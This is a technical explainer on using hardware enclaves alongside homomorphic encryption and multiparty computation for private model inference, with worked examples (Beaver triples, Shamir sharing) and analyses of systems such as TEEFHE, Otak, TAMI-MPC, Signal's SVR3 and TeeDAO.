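### Why refreshing makes ciphertexts smaller

In Liu and Zhang's networks, each layer uses up two levels, or successive multiplications. One multiplies the data by the weights and the other squares the result. For c convolutional layers and f fully connected layers, the encryption therefore needs

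levels = 2 × (c + f).

With two layers of each kind, that makes 2 × (2 + 2) = 8 levels. If an enclave refreshed the ciphertexts after every layer, the encryption would need only two levels, however deep the network was. (Liu and Zhang actually gave this network seven levels, apparently because nothing needs squaring after the last layer.)

A ciphertext in this kind of scheme consists of two long lists of large numbers. In Liu and Zhang's settings, each level takes up about 30 bits of every number, and each number needs roughly another 80 bits regardless of how many levels there are. Larger numbers make the encryption easier to attack unless the lists get longer. At 128-bit security, lists of 8,192 numbers can safely use up to 218 bits per number, and lists of 16,384 can use up to 438.

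| | No refreshing | Refresh after every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Levels needed | 8 | 2 |
| Bits per number | 8 × 30 + 80 = 320 | 2 × 30 + 80 = 140 |
| Numbers in each list | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Size of a ciphertext | About 1.3 megabytes | About 0.3 megabytes |
| Values it can hold | 8,192 | 4,096 |

The smaller ciphertext holds half as many values, but the space needed per value still falls by a factor of about 2.3. Calculations also get faster. With the longer lists, Liu and Zhang took 40 milliseconds to multiply two ciphertexts at level 8 and 6.4 milliseconds at level 2, and shorter lists would reduce both times.

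There are far fewer refreshes than multiplications. In the smallest of Liu and Zhang's networks timed above, the first layer performs 1,225 multiplications but produces only 25 ciphertexts. Wang and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per refresh for lists of 8,192. At that rate, refreshing all 25 ciphertexts would take 1.1 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the layer. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different machines, schemes and security levels.

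### How much faster is it?

Wang and colleagues compared refreshing in an SGX enclave with bootstrapping in a development version of Microsoft's HE library, using one processor core.

| Numbers in each list | Multiplying two ciphertexts | Refresh in the enclave | Bootstrapping in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.8 milliseconds | 5.5 milliseconds | Not possible |
| 8,192 | 38 milliseconds | 44 milliseconds | Not possible |
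| 16,384 | 154 milliseconds | 143 milliseconds | 35 minutes |
| 32,768 | 694 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds | 14 hours |

Refreshing a ciphertext in an enclave takes about as much computation as one or two multiplications. Ciphertexts with short lists of moduli cannot be bootstrapped, because bootstrapping uses more successive multiplications than they allow. An enclave can refresh them if they allow at least one multiplication.

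They also trained a small model to predict disease from 500 genetic records. With software alone, one round of training took 6,697 seconds and 50 gigabytes of memory. With the enclave and lists of 4,096, it took 81 seconds and 5 refreshes. With lists of 2,048, it took 35 seconds, 505 refreshes and under a quarter of a gigabyte. The software-only version could complete ten rounds before its first bootstrap, so the 190-fold speedup with lists of 2,048 came from smaller ciphertexts, not faster bootstrapping.

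The comparison with bootstrapping is out of date because GPU software now bootstraps in well under half a second, while the enclave takes 1.4 seconds with its longest lists. Wang and colleagues also used 80-bit security, below the now usual 128 bits. The enclave's lasting advantage is that it allows small ciphertexts, and it could refresh more of them at once with more cores.

Transformers might benefit more if the enclave did slightly more than refresh ciphertexts. The enclave already has the decrypted value during a refresh, so before encrypting it again it could compute exact results for the functions that HE has to approximate with polynomials. Wang and colleagues expect that moving more of the computation into the enclave could make it much faster, but warn that this would open new side channels.

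### What refreshing exposes

Ordinary bootstrapping gives the host an encrypted copy of the hospital's secret key. TEEFHE instead puts the unencrypted key in an enclave, so a host that breaks into the enclave can decrypt the current scan and every earlier scan it has kept that was encrypted with that key.

To protect against side channels, Wang and colleagues ran the encryption and decryption code with different secrets, recorded which instructions and memory addresses it used, and rewrote every part where the pattern depended on the secret. In one case, the program took an extra step whenever a bit of a secret number was 1. The repaired code ran at the same speed. However, on a current server chip, these repairs would not stop an attack such as TEE.fail, which exploits repeated values in memory as well as the pattern of addresses.

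They also assumed a semi-honest host. A malicious host can run a different model or return a false diagnosis, because the enclave refreshes any ciphertext, whatever its source. But the enclave returns only ciphertexts, so the host cannot use it to read a scan directly, whereas an accomplice could in Liu and Zhang's protocol.

TEEFHE has no separate role for a model owner. The host can read the weights unless the company encrypts them under the hospital's public key, and then the host and the hospital could collude to decrypt them. Generating the key inside the enclave, as Liu and Zhang do, would prevent this collusion, but breaking the enclave would then expose the weights as well.

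### Who should hold the HE key?

| Design | Who holds the HE secret key | Weights outside the enclave | What the host gets by breaking the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE inside the enclave | Hospital | Encrypted with an ordinary key | Weights |
| Integrity-only enclave (Argos) | Hospital | Readable | No new secrets, but it can falsify results |
| Enclave as key holder | Enclave | Encrypted with HE | Weights and all hospitals' scans |
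| Enclave as refresher | Hospital and enclave | Usually readable | All scans sent under that hospital's key |

Even when multi-key HE gives the company and the hospital a key each, a third-party server can steal the model through an undetectable attack described in *SONNI* (2025). The paper's proposed defence checks that the server computed correctly without revealing honest clients' data. For a model with 32,000 parameters, the chance that the defence fails to protect privacy is about 1 in 10²⁸. The attack suggests that a separate host's work needs to be checked, by an enclave or by cryptography, however the owners divide the keys.

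The enclave that holds the key can run on a different machine from the host's. Wang and colleagues put the refreshing enclaves and the computing machines on separate servers. In a decentralised network, the small enclave could run in a data centre that both owners accept, while an anonymous host computes on ciphertexts without physical access to the key. For Liu and Zhang's smallest neural network, refreshing after both convolutional layers would mean sending 29 ciphertexts, or about 8 megabytes, each way.

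If both owners trust an enclave with the key, they could also let it run the model on readable data, which would be thousands of times faster. The original objection to this was that enclaves had little memory and no GPUs, but protected GPUs have largely removed it. Combining HE with a small enclave still leaves less code to audit and fewer readable values to leak, but those benefits would have to justify the slowdown, and Liu and Zhang's protocol also introduces a new way to steal data. When the hospital keeps the only key, HE keeps the scan encrypted even if someone breaks the chip, which an enclave cannot do.

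## How can an enclave speed up multiparty computation without seeing the secrets?

An enclave can make the random numbers that multiparty computation (MPC) uses up as it runs. The scan and the weights never enter the enclave, and the hosts avoid much of the network traffic that makes MPC slow. But those random numbers hide the scan and the weights from the hosts, so a host that steals them can uncover both.

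### Offline and online phases

Most recent MPC protocols for practical use run in two phases. In the offline phase, the hosts prepare matched random values, called correlated randomness. These values don't depend on the scan or the weights, so the hosts can prepare them overnight, before the hospital has a scan to send. In the online phase, the hosts use them to compute on shares of the real data. According to *SoK*, Sun and Makri's survey of such protocols, Donald Beaver introduced the most common kind of correlated randomness in 1991, and Orlandi made its production a separate phase in 2009.

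A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Each host holds a share of each number, but neither knows the numbers themselves. Suppose the hosts want to multiply a pixel, x = 7, by a weight, y = 5, using a triple with a = 12, b = 9 and c = 108.

| | Host A's share | Host B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (pixel) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| y (weight) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| a | 10 | 2 | 12 |
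| b | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| c | 100 | 8 | 108 |

1. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of x. Host A gets −7 and host B gets 2. They exchange these numbers and add them, so both learn that x − a = −5.
2. They do the same with y and b, and learn that y − b = −4.
3. Each host takes its share of c, adds −5 times its share of b, and adds −4 times its share of a. Host A also adds (−5) × (−4) = 20.
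4. Host A now has 100 − 20 − 40 + 20 = 60, and host B has 8 − 25 − 8 = −25. Together these make 35, which is 7 × 5.

The method works because 7 is 12 − 5 and 5 is 9 − 4. Multiplying out (12 − 5) × (9 − 4) gives 108 − 45 − 48 + 20 = 35, and each host can compute its part of that sum on its own. Real shares wrap around, as in the earlier MPC example, so the −5 reveals nothing about the pixel. *LRD-MPC* (2026) uses the same steps to multiply whole matrices, with random matrices in place of a, b and c.

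The hosts can use each mask for only one secret. If they hid a second pixel, 10, with the same 12, they would open −2. By comparing −2 with −5, they would learn that the second pixel is 3 higher than the first.

### Why the randomness is expensive

A trusted dealer could pick 12 and 9, multiply them, and give each host its shares. Without a dealer, host A can pick 10 and 4 at random, and host B can pick 2 and 5, but the product c has to equal (10 + 2) × (4 + 5). That product includes 10 × 5 and 2 × 4, which mix the two hosts' numbers, so the hosts are back to the problem they were trying to solve.

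The hosts can compute these terms with homomorphic encryption (HE) or with oblivious transfer, where one host offers two messages and the other receives one without revealing which. Both are slow. For SPDZ, a 2012 protocol that also guards against malicious parties, Sun and Makri list 13 milliseconds of computation to make a triple and 0.05 milliseconds to use it. Later protocols make triples much faster, but neural networks need many of them. *FESC* (2026), a system that mixes HE and MPC to classify long documents, needs 446 million triples for a document of 2,048 tokens. A dealer would have to send 14.7 gigabytes, while making the triples without a dealer would take an estimated 134 gigabytes of traffic.

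A newer technique reduces the traffic. The parties exchange short seeds, and each expands its own seed into long random strings that match the other's (*Correlated Pseudorandomness from the Hardness of Quasi-Abelian Decoding*, 2023). The expansion takes a lot of computation but no communication. Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silentflow* that the technique suits powerful machines better than sensors or portable medical devices. A small device lacks the memory to store all the randomness, so it has to work in small batches and repeat part of the setup traffic for each one.

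### The enclave as dealer

An enclave can act as the dealer. In the simplest arrangement, the enclaves on hosts A and B agree on a secret seed and expand it with the same program. Both enclaves then generate the numbers 12, 9 and 108 and split them the same way. Host A's enclave releases only 10, 4 and 100, and host B's releases only 2, 5 and 8. After the enclaves have agreed on the seed, the hosts exchange nothing until the online phase.

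*Correlated Randomness Teleportation via Semi-trusted Hardware* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs an enclave on only one side. To prepare oblivious transfers, the sender and the receiver each give a random seed to an enclave on the receiver's machine. The sender expands its seed into pairs of random strings, and the enclave gives the receiver one string from each pair. Over a simulated 100 Mbps connection, preparing 10 million transfers took the receiver about 0.1 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for an established method that uses no enclave. The enclave can also build garbled circuits on the machine that will evaluate them, so nobody has to send them. This made two-party computation 43 to 47 times faster over the same connection.

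A faulty or hostile enclave could also hand out wrong numbers. If it gave the hosts shares of 109 instead of 108, they would compute 36 without noticing the error. To catch this, Lu and colleagues have the sender hash the values that the enclave should have produced, and the receiver compares that hash with what the enclave delivered. *Do Not Skip Over the Offline* (2025) also uses small security hardware to produce correlated randomness that the parties can check.

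Checking protects the result but not the secrets. The dealer knows that a is 12, and the hosts know that x − a is −5. Anyone with both numbers can add them to get the pixel, 7. The same goes for the weight, since 9 − 4 = 5. *Morse-STF* (2021) points out that a dealer that only sends numbers can't do this alone. *Chameleon* (2018) notes that this protection can fail if the dealer colludes with one of the hosts or reads the traffic between them. Encrypting that traffic prevents the second failure.

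When the dealer is an enclave inside host A, host A already has the −5 and can get the 12 by breaking its own chip. Lu and colleagues prove their protocol secure against an attacker who controls either the hardware or one of the parties, but not both. Their proof covers a chip maker who has built in a back door but isn't colluding with any host. It doesn't cover a host who attaches a memory interposer to its own machine, which is the main danger in a permissionless network.

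### Otak

Otak, a system that Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, built, fits the case with three owners. It runs a neural network on two clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and hides both the weights and the scan from each of them. The clouds must not collude. In the hospital example, it works like this:

1. **Setup.** The enclaves in the two clouds agree on a shared seed. The clouds' ordinary machines jointly generate a key for making triples, which neither of them knows in full.
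2. **Loading the model.** The company splits its weights into two shares and sends one to each cloud. The clouds subtract a random mask from the weights and open the result, like the −4 above. The weights stay the same, so one mask serves for every later scan.
3. **Preprocessing.** For each scan, the ordinary machines make the rest of the triples, and the enclaves make keys for the activation functions.
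4. **Online.** The hospital splits the scan between the clouds. In each layer, the clouds multiply by the weights using the triples and apply the activation function using the keys.
5. **Result.** Each cloud sends the hospital its share of the diagnosis, and the hospital adds them up.

The keys come from function secret sharing, which splits a function into two pieces. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the function, but their outputs add up to the function's output. Suppose the clouds hold shares of 35 and want to apply ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The enclaves pick a random mask, say 20, and split the function "subtract 20, then apply ReLU" into two keys. Each cloud adds its share of the mask to its share of 35, and the clouds combine the results to reveal the total, 55. Each cloud then evaluates its own key at 55. One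 might get 50 and the other −15, which add up to 35.

For each ReLU, the clouds send each other 18 bytes, compared with 8.3 kilobytes for a garbled circuit, but the computation takes 1.3 milliseconds instead of 0.45.

In Nawaz and colleagues' first design, the enclaves also made the triples. This took a lot of code, because they had to multiply matrices and keep track of a mask for every layer of every model. The final design moves this work to the ordinary machines using homomorphic secret sharing, in which each cloud encrypts its part of the random numbers, sends it to the other, and computes its share of the product by itself. For a vector of 128 numbers, the traffic fell from more than 1,000 times the vector's size to 16 times.

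The enclaves contain only 1,300 lines of code, compared with 19,000 and 38,000 in two earlier systems that ran the whole model in an enclave. The company and the hospital both have to trust this code, so it helps that it is short enough for them to read in full.

#### Three makers instead of one

With one enclave per cloud, both enclaves have the same seed, so either cloud can learn the mask, 20, by breaking its own enclave. It also sees the 55, so it knows that the hidden number is 35. This doesn't immediately reveal the pixel or the weight, because 7 × 5 and 35 × 1 both equal 35. But the cloud can pose as a customer. If it sends a pixel of 2 and finds a hidden number of 10, the weight must be 5, and the hospital's pixel was 35 ÷ 5 = 7. A real layer combines many pixels and weights, so the cloud would need many queries and some linear algebra.

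Nawaz and colleagues therefore put three enclaves from different makers in each cloud. Each maker's enclaves choose one part of the mask, and the parts add up to the whole, as 3, 6 and 11 add up to 20. The three enclaves in a cloud then run a small MPC protocol among themselves to produce the keys. The secrets stay safe even if an attacker breaks every enclave from one maker in both clouds. The enclaves exchange far more data, but only inside a cloud, where traffic is free.

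The major clouds offered only Intel's enclaves at the time, so the tests used two SGX machines and an ordinary AMD machine for each set of three. AMD's enclaves are now widely available, but the TEE.fail attack works against both Intel's and AMD's, which weakens the assumption that different makers' chips fail independently. A host that uses the attack could defeat the enclaves of two of the three makers, and the design tolerates the failure of only one.

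#### What Otak costs

Nawaz and colleagues converted processor time and network traffic into dollars, using the cloud providers' prices. With three enclaves per cloud, Otak cost 5.4 to 385 times less than earlier cryptographic systems. The table gives their estimates for ResNet-32, an image classifier and the largest model they tested.

| System | Are the weights hidden from both machines? | Cost of 1,000 predictions |
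|---|---|---|
| SPDZ (cheaper version) | Yes | $4,919 |
| DELPHI | No, one machine reads them | $302 |
| Otak, three enclaves per cloud | Yes | $56 |
| Otak, one enclave per cloud | Yes | $11 |

The factor of 5.4 comes from the comparison with DELPHI in this table. The factor of 385 comes from a comparison with a version of SPDZ on a small model for recognising spoken letters.

The saving depends on what the clouds charge for traffic. DELPHI sends about 6 gigabytes per image, which accounts for nearly all of its cost at $0.05 per gigabyte. Otak sends 60 megabytes, so traffic costs about $3 per 1,000 images, and processor time makes up the rest of its cost. Otak uses up to 14 times as much processor time as earlier systems, so it would lose its price advantage over DELPHI wherever traffic is free. It was faster than SPDZ but took up to 10 times as long as DELPHI to give an answer. Its accuracy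 was up to 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the unprotected models because it rounds their numbers.

Otak assumes semi-honest clouds, so a cloud that alters its share can falsify the diagnosis without being detected. Attesting the enclaves doesn't prevent this, because they take no part in the online phase.

### TAMI-MPC

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to speed up comparisons, which dominate the non-linear parts of a neural network. It has two parties. In the hospital example, these would be a small device at the hospital and the company's server, which can read the weights. The system doesn't cover a separate host.

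The server first multiplies the encrypted scan by the weights. With the pixel of 7 and the weight of 5, the result is 35. The server subtracts a random mask, say 20, before sending the result back, so the hospital's device decrypts 15 and the server keeps 20. Without the mask, the hospital could divide 35 by 7 and learn the weight. The two sides must then check whether 15 + 20 is positive without showing each other their numbers.

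The usual protocol cuts a 32-bit number into eight blocks of 4 bits. It compares the blocks using oblivious transfer, which takes two rounds of messages, and then merges the results in pairs, which takes another three. Li and colleagues reduce the five rounds to two:

- **Comparing the blocks takes one round.** In the usual protocol, the server begins by sending a disguised version of its mask. The mask doesn't depend on the scan, so the enclaves on both sides can generate it from a shared seed and work out this message in advance.
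- **Merging the results takes one round.** Both sides open all the masked results at once, then finish the multiplication alone. Multiplying three hidden bits this way requires shares of the three masks and of every product of them, seven values in all. Eight bits would require 255. The enclaves generate these from the seed without any traffic, and reusing some of them reduces the enclaves' work by a factor of more than 79.

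Li and colleagues also built a special-purpose circuit for the device. On a simulated mobile network with 100 Mbps and a delay of 80 milliseconds, the image classifier ResNet-50 took 108 seconds, 4.9 times faster than with Cheetah, an earlier two-party system. The language model BERT-base, run with a 64-core processor in place of the small device, took 380 seconds, compared with 2,828 for BumbleBee. On a fast local network, BERT-base took 272 seconds, compared with 701 for BumbleBee, so the gain is smaller when communication is faster.

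Even 272 seconds is much longer than the 25 seconds that HE software from You and colleagues takes to run BERT-base on one GPU, but the hardware differs, so the comparison is loose.

### What if the enclave fails earlier, or the seed survives?

Li and colleagues argue that TAMI-MPC protects both sides' secrets even if somebody compromises the enclave during online inference, because the enclave has finished its work by then. They make a broader claim for its forerunner, SilentFlow, that the scan and the weights stay secure "even if the TEE is compromised" at any point, because the enclaves handle only values that don't depend on the inputs. The Beaver triple shows when these claims hold.

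| When the attacker gets into the enclave | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| After the enclave has made the triple and erased both the triple and the seed | −5 | Nothing |
| While the enclave is making the triple | −5 and 12 | The pixel, 7 |
| Months later, with the seed still in the enclave | A recording of −5, and the seed, which produces 12 again | The pixel, 7, and every other secret masked with that seed |

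The claim for TAMI-MPC holds in the first case. The broader claim for SilentFlow fails in the second, because a number can be independent of the pixel and still be the only thing hiding it. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in TAMI-MPC, noting that the server's mask could reveal the weights, so the enclave discards it as soon as it has computed the message. In the example, a hospital that learned the mask of 20 could add it to its own 15 and divide by 7 to find the weight. The scan is also at risk, because the seed generates the random values that mask the device's messages. A company that broke its own enclave could unmask those messages and recover the scan.

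Discarding the mask does little good if the seed survives, and Li and colleagues don't describe erasing the seeds. SilentFlow sets up its seed once and derives all later batches from that setup. Otak also uses the same seeds for every request. A host could therefore record the opened numbers for months, then break the enclave once to unmask them.

After each batch, the enclave could replace its seed with a hash of the seed and erase the old one. Because the hash can't be reversed, a later break-in would expose only later scans. But erasing the old seed requires writing to memory, and the DDRop attack makes memory discard selected writes. A host that can mount this attack might be able to keep an old seed in place.

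The phases are also less separate than the claim suggests. Li and colleagues explain that small devices lack the memory to store all the randomness in advance, so they generate it just before they need it. While a device computes the network's first layer online, its enclave may still be generating randomness for later layers. An attacker who breaks into the enclave at that moment can read the masks for those layers.

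A host with a stolen attestation key can run a fake enclave that passes the other side's check and takes part in agreeing on the seed. The host can then generate every mask itself, without breaking into the real enclave.

### Compared with an enclave that receives the data

Many earlier systems send the scan and the weights into the enclave, which is far faster. Nawaz and colleagues cite PRIVADO, which runs a whole neural network in an SGX enclave with less than 20% overhead. Choi and colleagues' design, as Lu and colleagues summarise it, alternates between the enclave for the less sensitive inputs and garbled circuits for the rest.

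An enclave that only generates randomness protects better against some attackers than one that handles the secrets. A side channel can reveal its random numbers but not the scan, so an attacker who sees only the enclave's memory accesses, and not the opened numbers, learns nothing useful. The same is true of a chip maker with a back door. But a host that breaks its own enclave before the online phase eventually gets the secrets from either kind.

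| Design | Somebody breaks the enclave | Parties collude | The host deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave receives the scan and weights | Both exposed at once | No further loss, if both owners have checked the code | Attestation reveals altered code |
| Otak, one enclave per cloud | A cloud that breaks its enclave can work out the scans and weights | Both exposed if the clouds collude | False diagnosis without warning; secrets may leak too |
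| Otak, three makers per cloud | No loss if only one maker's chips fail | Both exposed if the clouds collude | False diagnosis without warning; secrets may leak too |
| TAMI-MPC | The hospital can work out the weights, or the company the scan, unless the seed and masks are already gone | The two parties are the owners, so neither gains | False diagnosis without warning; secrets may leak too |

### Keeping the dealer away from the hosts

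The main weakness of these designs is that the machine that sees the −5 also contains the enclave that holds the 12. A network could put the dealer's enclave on a third machine, in a data centre both owners accept, and let anonymous hosts run the online phase. An attacker would then have to break the enclave and also control one of the hosts or tap their traffic. The third machine would have to send the randomness over the network, which would lose part of the saving. For the long document in *FESC*, sending 14.7 gigabytes would take about 20 minutes at 100 Mbps, compared with roughly three hours for the 134 gigabytes needed without a dealer. The online phase takes 77 minutes on one GPU, so this transfer wouldn't be the slowest part.

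Arcium, a decentralised network for MPC, has one protocol that uses a trusted dealer and one that doesn't. Manticore, which uses the dealer, is faster but assumes semi-honest hosts, and Arcium's *Cerberus vs Manticore* recommends it for networks that admit only trusted operators. According to Arcium's *MPC protocols*, the company's current tools support Cerberus, which keeps the data private as long as at least one host is honest and stops when it detects a fault. Cerberus also needs randomness prepared in advance. A carefully placed enclave could act as Manticore's dealer, but the hosts would still have to be semi-honest.

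The dealer might not have to stay online for long. *Preprocessing for Life* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols in which a single setup supports a lifetime of online computations. One of the three parties can go offline after sending its first messages. If an enclave took that role and then erased its memory, it would have to withstand attack only during the setup, not for as long as the hospital keeps sending scans.

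## What is gained by splitting secrets across several enclaves?

If an owner splits a secret so that no single enclave holds all of it, an attacker has to break several enclaves to read it. With three enclaves that fail independently, this can make a leak about ten times less likely. The gain shrinks if one method breaks every chip. Computing on the pieces is also as slow as other multiparty computation (MPC).

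### Copies protect the answer but endanger the secret

Suppose the company in the hospital example runs its model in three enclaves on three hosts' machines, and the hospital sends its scan to all three. This makes a false diagnosis easier to catch but the model and the scan easier to steal, an asymmetry that *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes. One honest host is enough to reveal that a diagnosis is false, but the hospital needs two matching answers to guess which diagnosis is right.

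Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three enclaves. A false diagnosis goes unnoticed only if the attacker breaks all three, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. The secrets leak if the attacker breaks at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Secret sharing reverses the second effect. If the owners split their secrets with Shamir's method so that any two shares recover them, the attacker has to break at least two enclaves:

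3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Requiring all three shares lowers the chance to 0.1%, but losing any one machine then destroys the secret. The table assumes each machine also has an independent 10% chance of failing permanently.

| Shares needed to recover the secret | Chance of a leak | Chance of losing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| One (each enclave has a full copy) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
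| Three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Enclaves also strengthen secret sharing. If the shares stay inside enclaves, colluding hosts have to break the enclaves before they can pool the shares. This matters most in a permissionless network, where one person may own several of the hosts.

### When one method breaks every chip

The 2.8% figure assumes that breaking one enclave doesn't help with the next. The physical attacks of 2025 undermine that assumption, because the same cheap equipment worked on both Intel and AMD chips. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker has a method that breaks all three enclaves. To keep the total risk for each enclave at 10%, the independent part of the risk must be about 5.3%. The chance that a secret split into two-of-three shares leaks is then

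5% + 95% × 0.8% = 5.8%,

where 0.8% is the chance of breaking at least two enclaves separately.

| Shares needed to recover the secret | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Two | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If half of each enclave's risk comes from an attack method that works on all of them, splitting the secret makes a leak about three times less likely, rather than ten times. Requiring the third share barely helps, because the shared method accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Otak, which uses three chip makers to prepare its random numbers, has the same weakness.

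A physical attacker has to reach each machine, so a machine's location matters as much as who made its chip. One person can attack three different chips in the same place with the same equipment, but would need to break into three data centres to attack identical chips housed by three companies. A software flaw, however, affects identical chips wherever they are. A careful design therefore uses different chips and houses them with different companies.

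### Signal's recovery keys

The messaging service Signal splits secrets across several enclaves to protect its users' backup keys. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so a user who loses their phone also loses the key to their message history. Signal wants to let users recover the key with a short PIN, without Signal being able to read the key. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so the system has to limit guesses.

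Earlier recovery systems relied on one type of secure hardware to do this. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe a replacement called SVR3, which divides the job among Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. Recovery works like this:

1. The user proves control of their phone number with a text-message code and enters the PIN.
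2. The phone checks the attestation of an enclave at each cloud provider, then sends each one a disguised version of the PIN.
3. Each enclave counts the attempt, processes the disguised PIN with a key of its own and returns the result. It does not learn whether the PIN was right.
4. The phone combines the three results. If the PIN was correct, this recovers the user's secret.

After a fixed number of attempts, the enclaves delete their keys for that user. Recovery needs all three providers, so an attacker who has broken two of them still gets only as many guesses as the third allows.

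The attacker might also try to reset the guess counter by restoring an old copy of an enclave's memory. To prevent this, each provider's enclaves keep copies of the counter on several servers, which must agree on every change. In production, each provider has seven servers, and the counter stays correct even if an attacker rolls back two of them at once.

Recovery takes 365 milliseconds on average, and the servers cost about a quarter of a cent per user per year. When Connell and colleagues published the design, Signal had rolled out part of it to millions of users and was still deploying the rest.

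Because recovery needs all three providers, a failure at any one of them stops it. Users who still have their phones can make a new backup, but anyone who loses their phone before doing so cannot get the key back. In its notes on the previous version, Signal writes that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one".

The three parts are not completely independent. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so that part of the protection depends on Amazon's staff and buildings. All three cloud providers are also American companies, so one government could send legal orders to each of them.

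A company could protect the key to its encrypted weights in a similar way, with three clouds each holding a share and a host's enclave collecting the shares after passing attestation. This would protect the key in storage, but the host's enclave would still need the whole key and the decrypted weights to run the model. Splitting the key would not stop a forged attestation either, because all three clouds would check the same signature and accept it.

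### TeeDAO: computing without reassembling the secret

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping the secret split while the enclaves compute on it. The group of enclaves, called a committee, can also change over time, so it can expel machines with known flaws. A committee has 3t + 1 members and is designed to survive the failure of t of them. Any t + 1 shares recover a secret, so a committee of four tolerates one broken enclave and a committee of seven tolerates two.

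TeeDAO runs in a cycle:

1. **Evidence.** Each enclave produces an attestation covering its code, its security version and a fresh public key. The other members check the signature, compare the code with the approved version, and look for the security version on the chip maker's list of revoked ones.
2. **Proposal.** One member, the leader, proposes to admit or remove a machine and attaches the evidence. Members can also accuse one another of breaking the protocol, using signed messages as proof. A member that makes a false accusation becomes a suspect itself.
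3. **Vote.** Every member repeats the checks before voting. The change needs the support of a quorum, so a dishonest leader cannot admit a machine alone.
4. **Refresh.** The new committee replaces the old shares with fresh ones. During this step, users may have to wait and retry their requests.
5. **Computation.** The members run approved programs on their shares using MPC, then sign the result. The protocol withstands malicious members, as long as there are no more than t of them.

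If a chip maker later reveals a flaw, users can look up which results came from a committee that included the affected machines.

#### How the shares change while the secret stays the same

A committee of four could split the secret 12 with Shamir's method by giving each member a point on the line 12 + 5x, where x is the member's number. The shares are then 17, 22, 27 and 32, and any two members can combine theirs to find the line and recover the 12.

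To refresh the shares, the members jointly create a second line that passes through zero, such as 3x. They add its values, 3, 6, 9 and 12, to their old shares and get 20, 28, 36 and 44. The new shares lie on the line 12 + 8x, so the secret is still 12, and nobody had to reassemble it.

Suppose an attacker stole the first member's share, 17, before the refresh and the second member's share, 28, afterwards. The line through these shares reaches 6 at x = 0, but the secret is 12. The real system uses large numbers that wrap around, so the wrong answer would reveal nothing about the secret.

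Refreshing shares matters most for secrets that have to last for years. In the earlier example of three enclaves and two-of-three shares, suppose each enclave has a 10% chance of being broken each year. An attacker who keeps every stolen share has a 41% chance of stealing any given share within five years, and a 37% chance of stealing at least two. If the enclaves refresh their shares every year and the network replaces broken machines each time, the attacker must steal two shares in the same year. The chance of recovering the secret within five years then falls to 1 − 0.972⁵ = 13%. However, refreshing cannot help once the attacker has stolen enough shares.

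#### Too few independent chips

Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different enclave implementations are unrelated and that an attacker never controls more than t members at once. To support the second assumption, TeeDAO limits how many members can use the same type of enclave. If at most t of the committee's 3t + 1 members can use the same type, the committee needs at least four types.

The prototype supports only three enclave technologies, Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, which comes from the chip maker Hygon. In the mixed-hardware tests, the committee of four had two TDX machines and the committee of seven had three. In both cases, a flaw in TDX alone would have exposed enough shares to recover every secret. SGX and TDX also depend on the same Intel signing component, so the limit on each type would not fully protect against a flaw at Intel.

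Attestation is another weak point. TeeDAO assumes that chip makers eventually announce flaws and revoke the affected versions. But Intel and AMD consider memory interposers outside their threat models, so a machine vulnerable to one may never appear on a revocation list. A host with a stolen Intel key could also forge an attestation that every member would accept. The cap on each type would then limit the number of members the forger could add, but it wouldn't keep the forger out.

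#### What the 18% measures

Xu and colleagues found that TeeDAO took less than 18% longer to run than ordinary MPC software that also uses Shamir secret sharing and guards against a malicious minority. They tested committees of four and seven TDX machines, each with eight virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The machines had 5-gigabit-per-second connections with round-trip times of 0.05–0.07 milliseconds.

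The overhead was negligible for summing products and for SecureNN, a neural-network test. It was below 10% for encrypting data and for finding the shortest path through a network, and highest for logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

These figures measure the overhead of adding enclaves to MPC, not the far larger overhead that would come from adding MPC to an enclave.

The mixed-hardware tests covered storage and membership changes, but not MPC. Four mixed machines stored about 25,000 items per second, compared with 20,000 for four SGX machines and 36,000 for four TDX machines. Removing a member from the mixed committee of seven took 5.5 seconds with 1,000 stored secrets. With TDX machines alone, the time for this step rose from 2.4 seconds for a committee of four to 36 seconds for a committee of 31.

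### When the parties trust enclaves unequally

TeeDAO requires everyone to accept the same committee. But a hospital might refuse to rely on an enclave for its patients' records, while a researcher might accept one for hiding a question. If the two sides choose the strictest option for everything, they have to run full MPC even where neither needs it.

*Hybrid Trust Multi-party Computation with Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework in which each party can trust another's enclave fully, partly or not at all. Partial trust means believing that the enclave's encryption routines keep their keys secret, but that side channels may leak the other data the enclave processes.

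Suppose a researcher wants to combine the records of Covid-19 patients who appear in two hospitals' databases:

1. The researcher sends the search condition to an enclave at each hospital.
2. Each enclave picks out the matching records from its own hospital's database.
3. The hospitals use MPC to match the selected records with each other, without showing one another their data.
4. Only the researcher gets the result.

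If a hospital breaks its own enclave, it learns the researcher's search condition but not the other hospital's records, so each party risks only what it agreed to entrust to the enclave.

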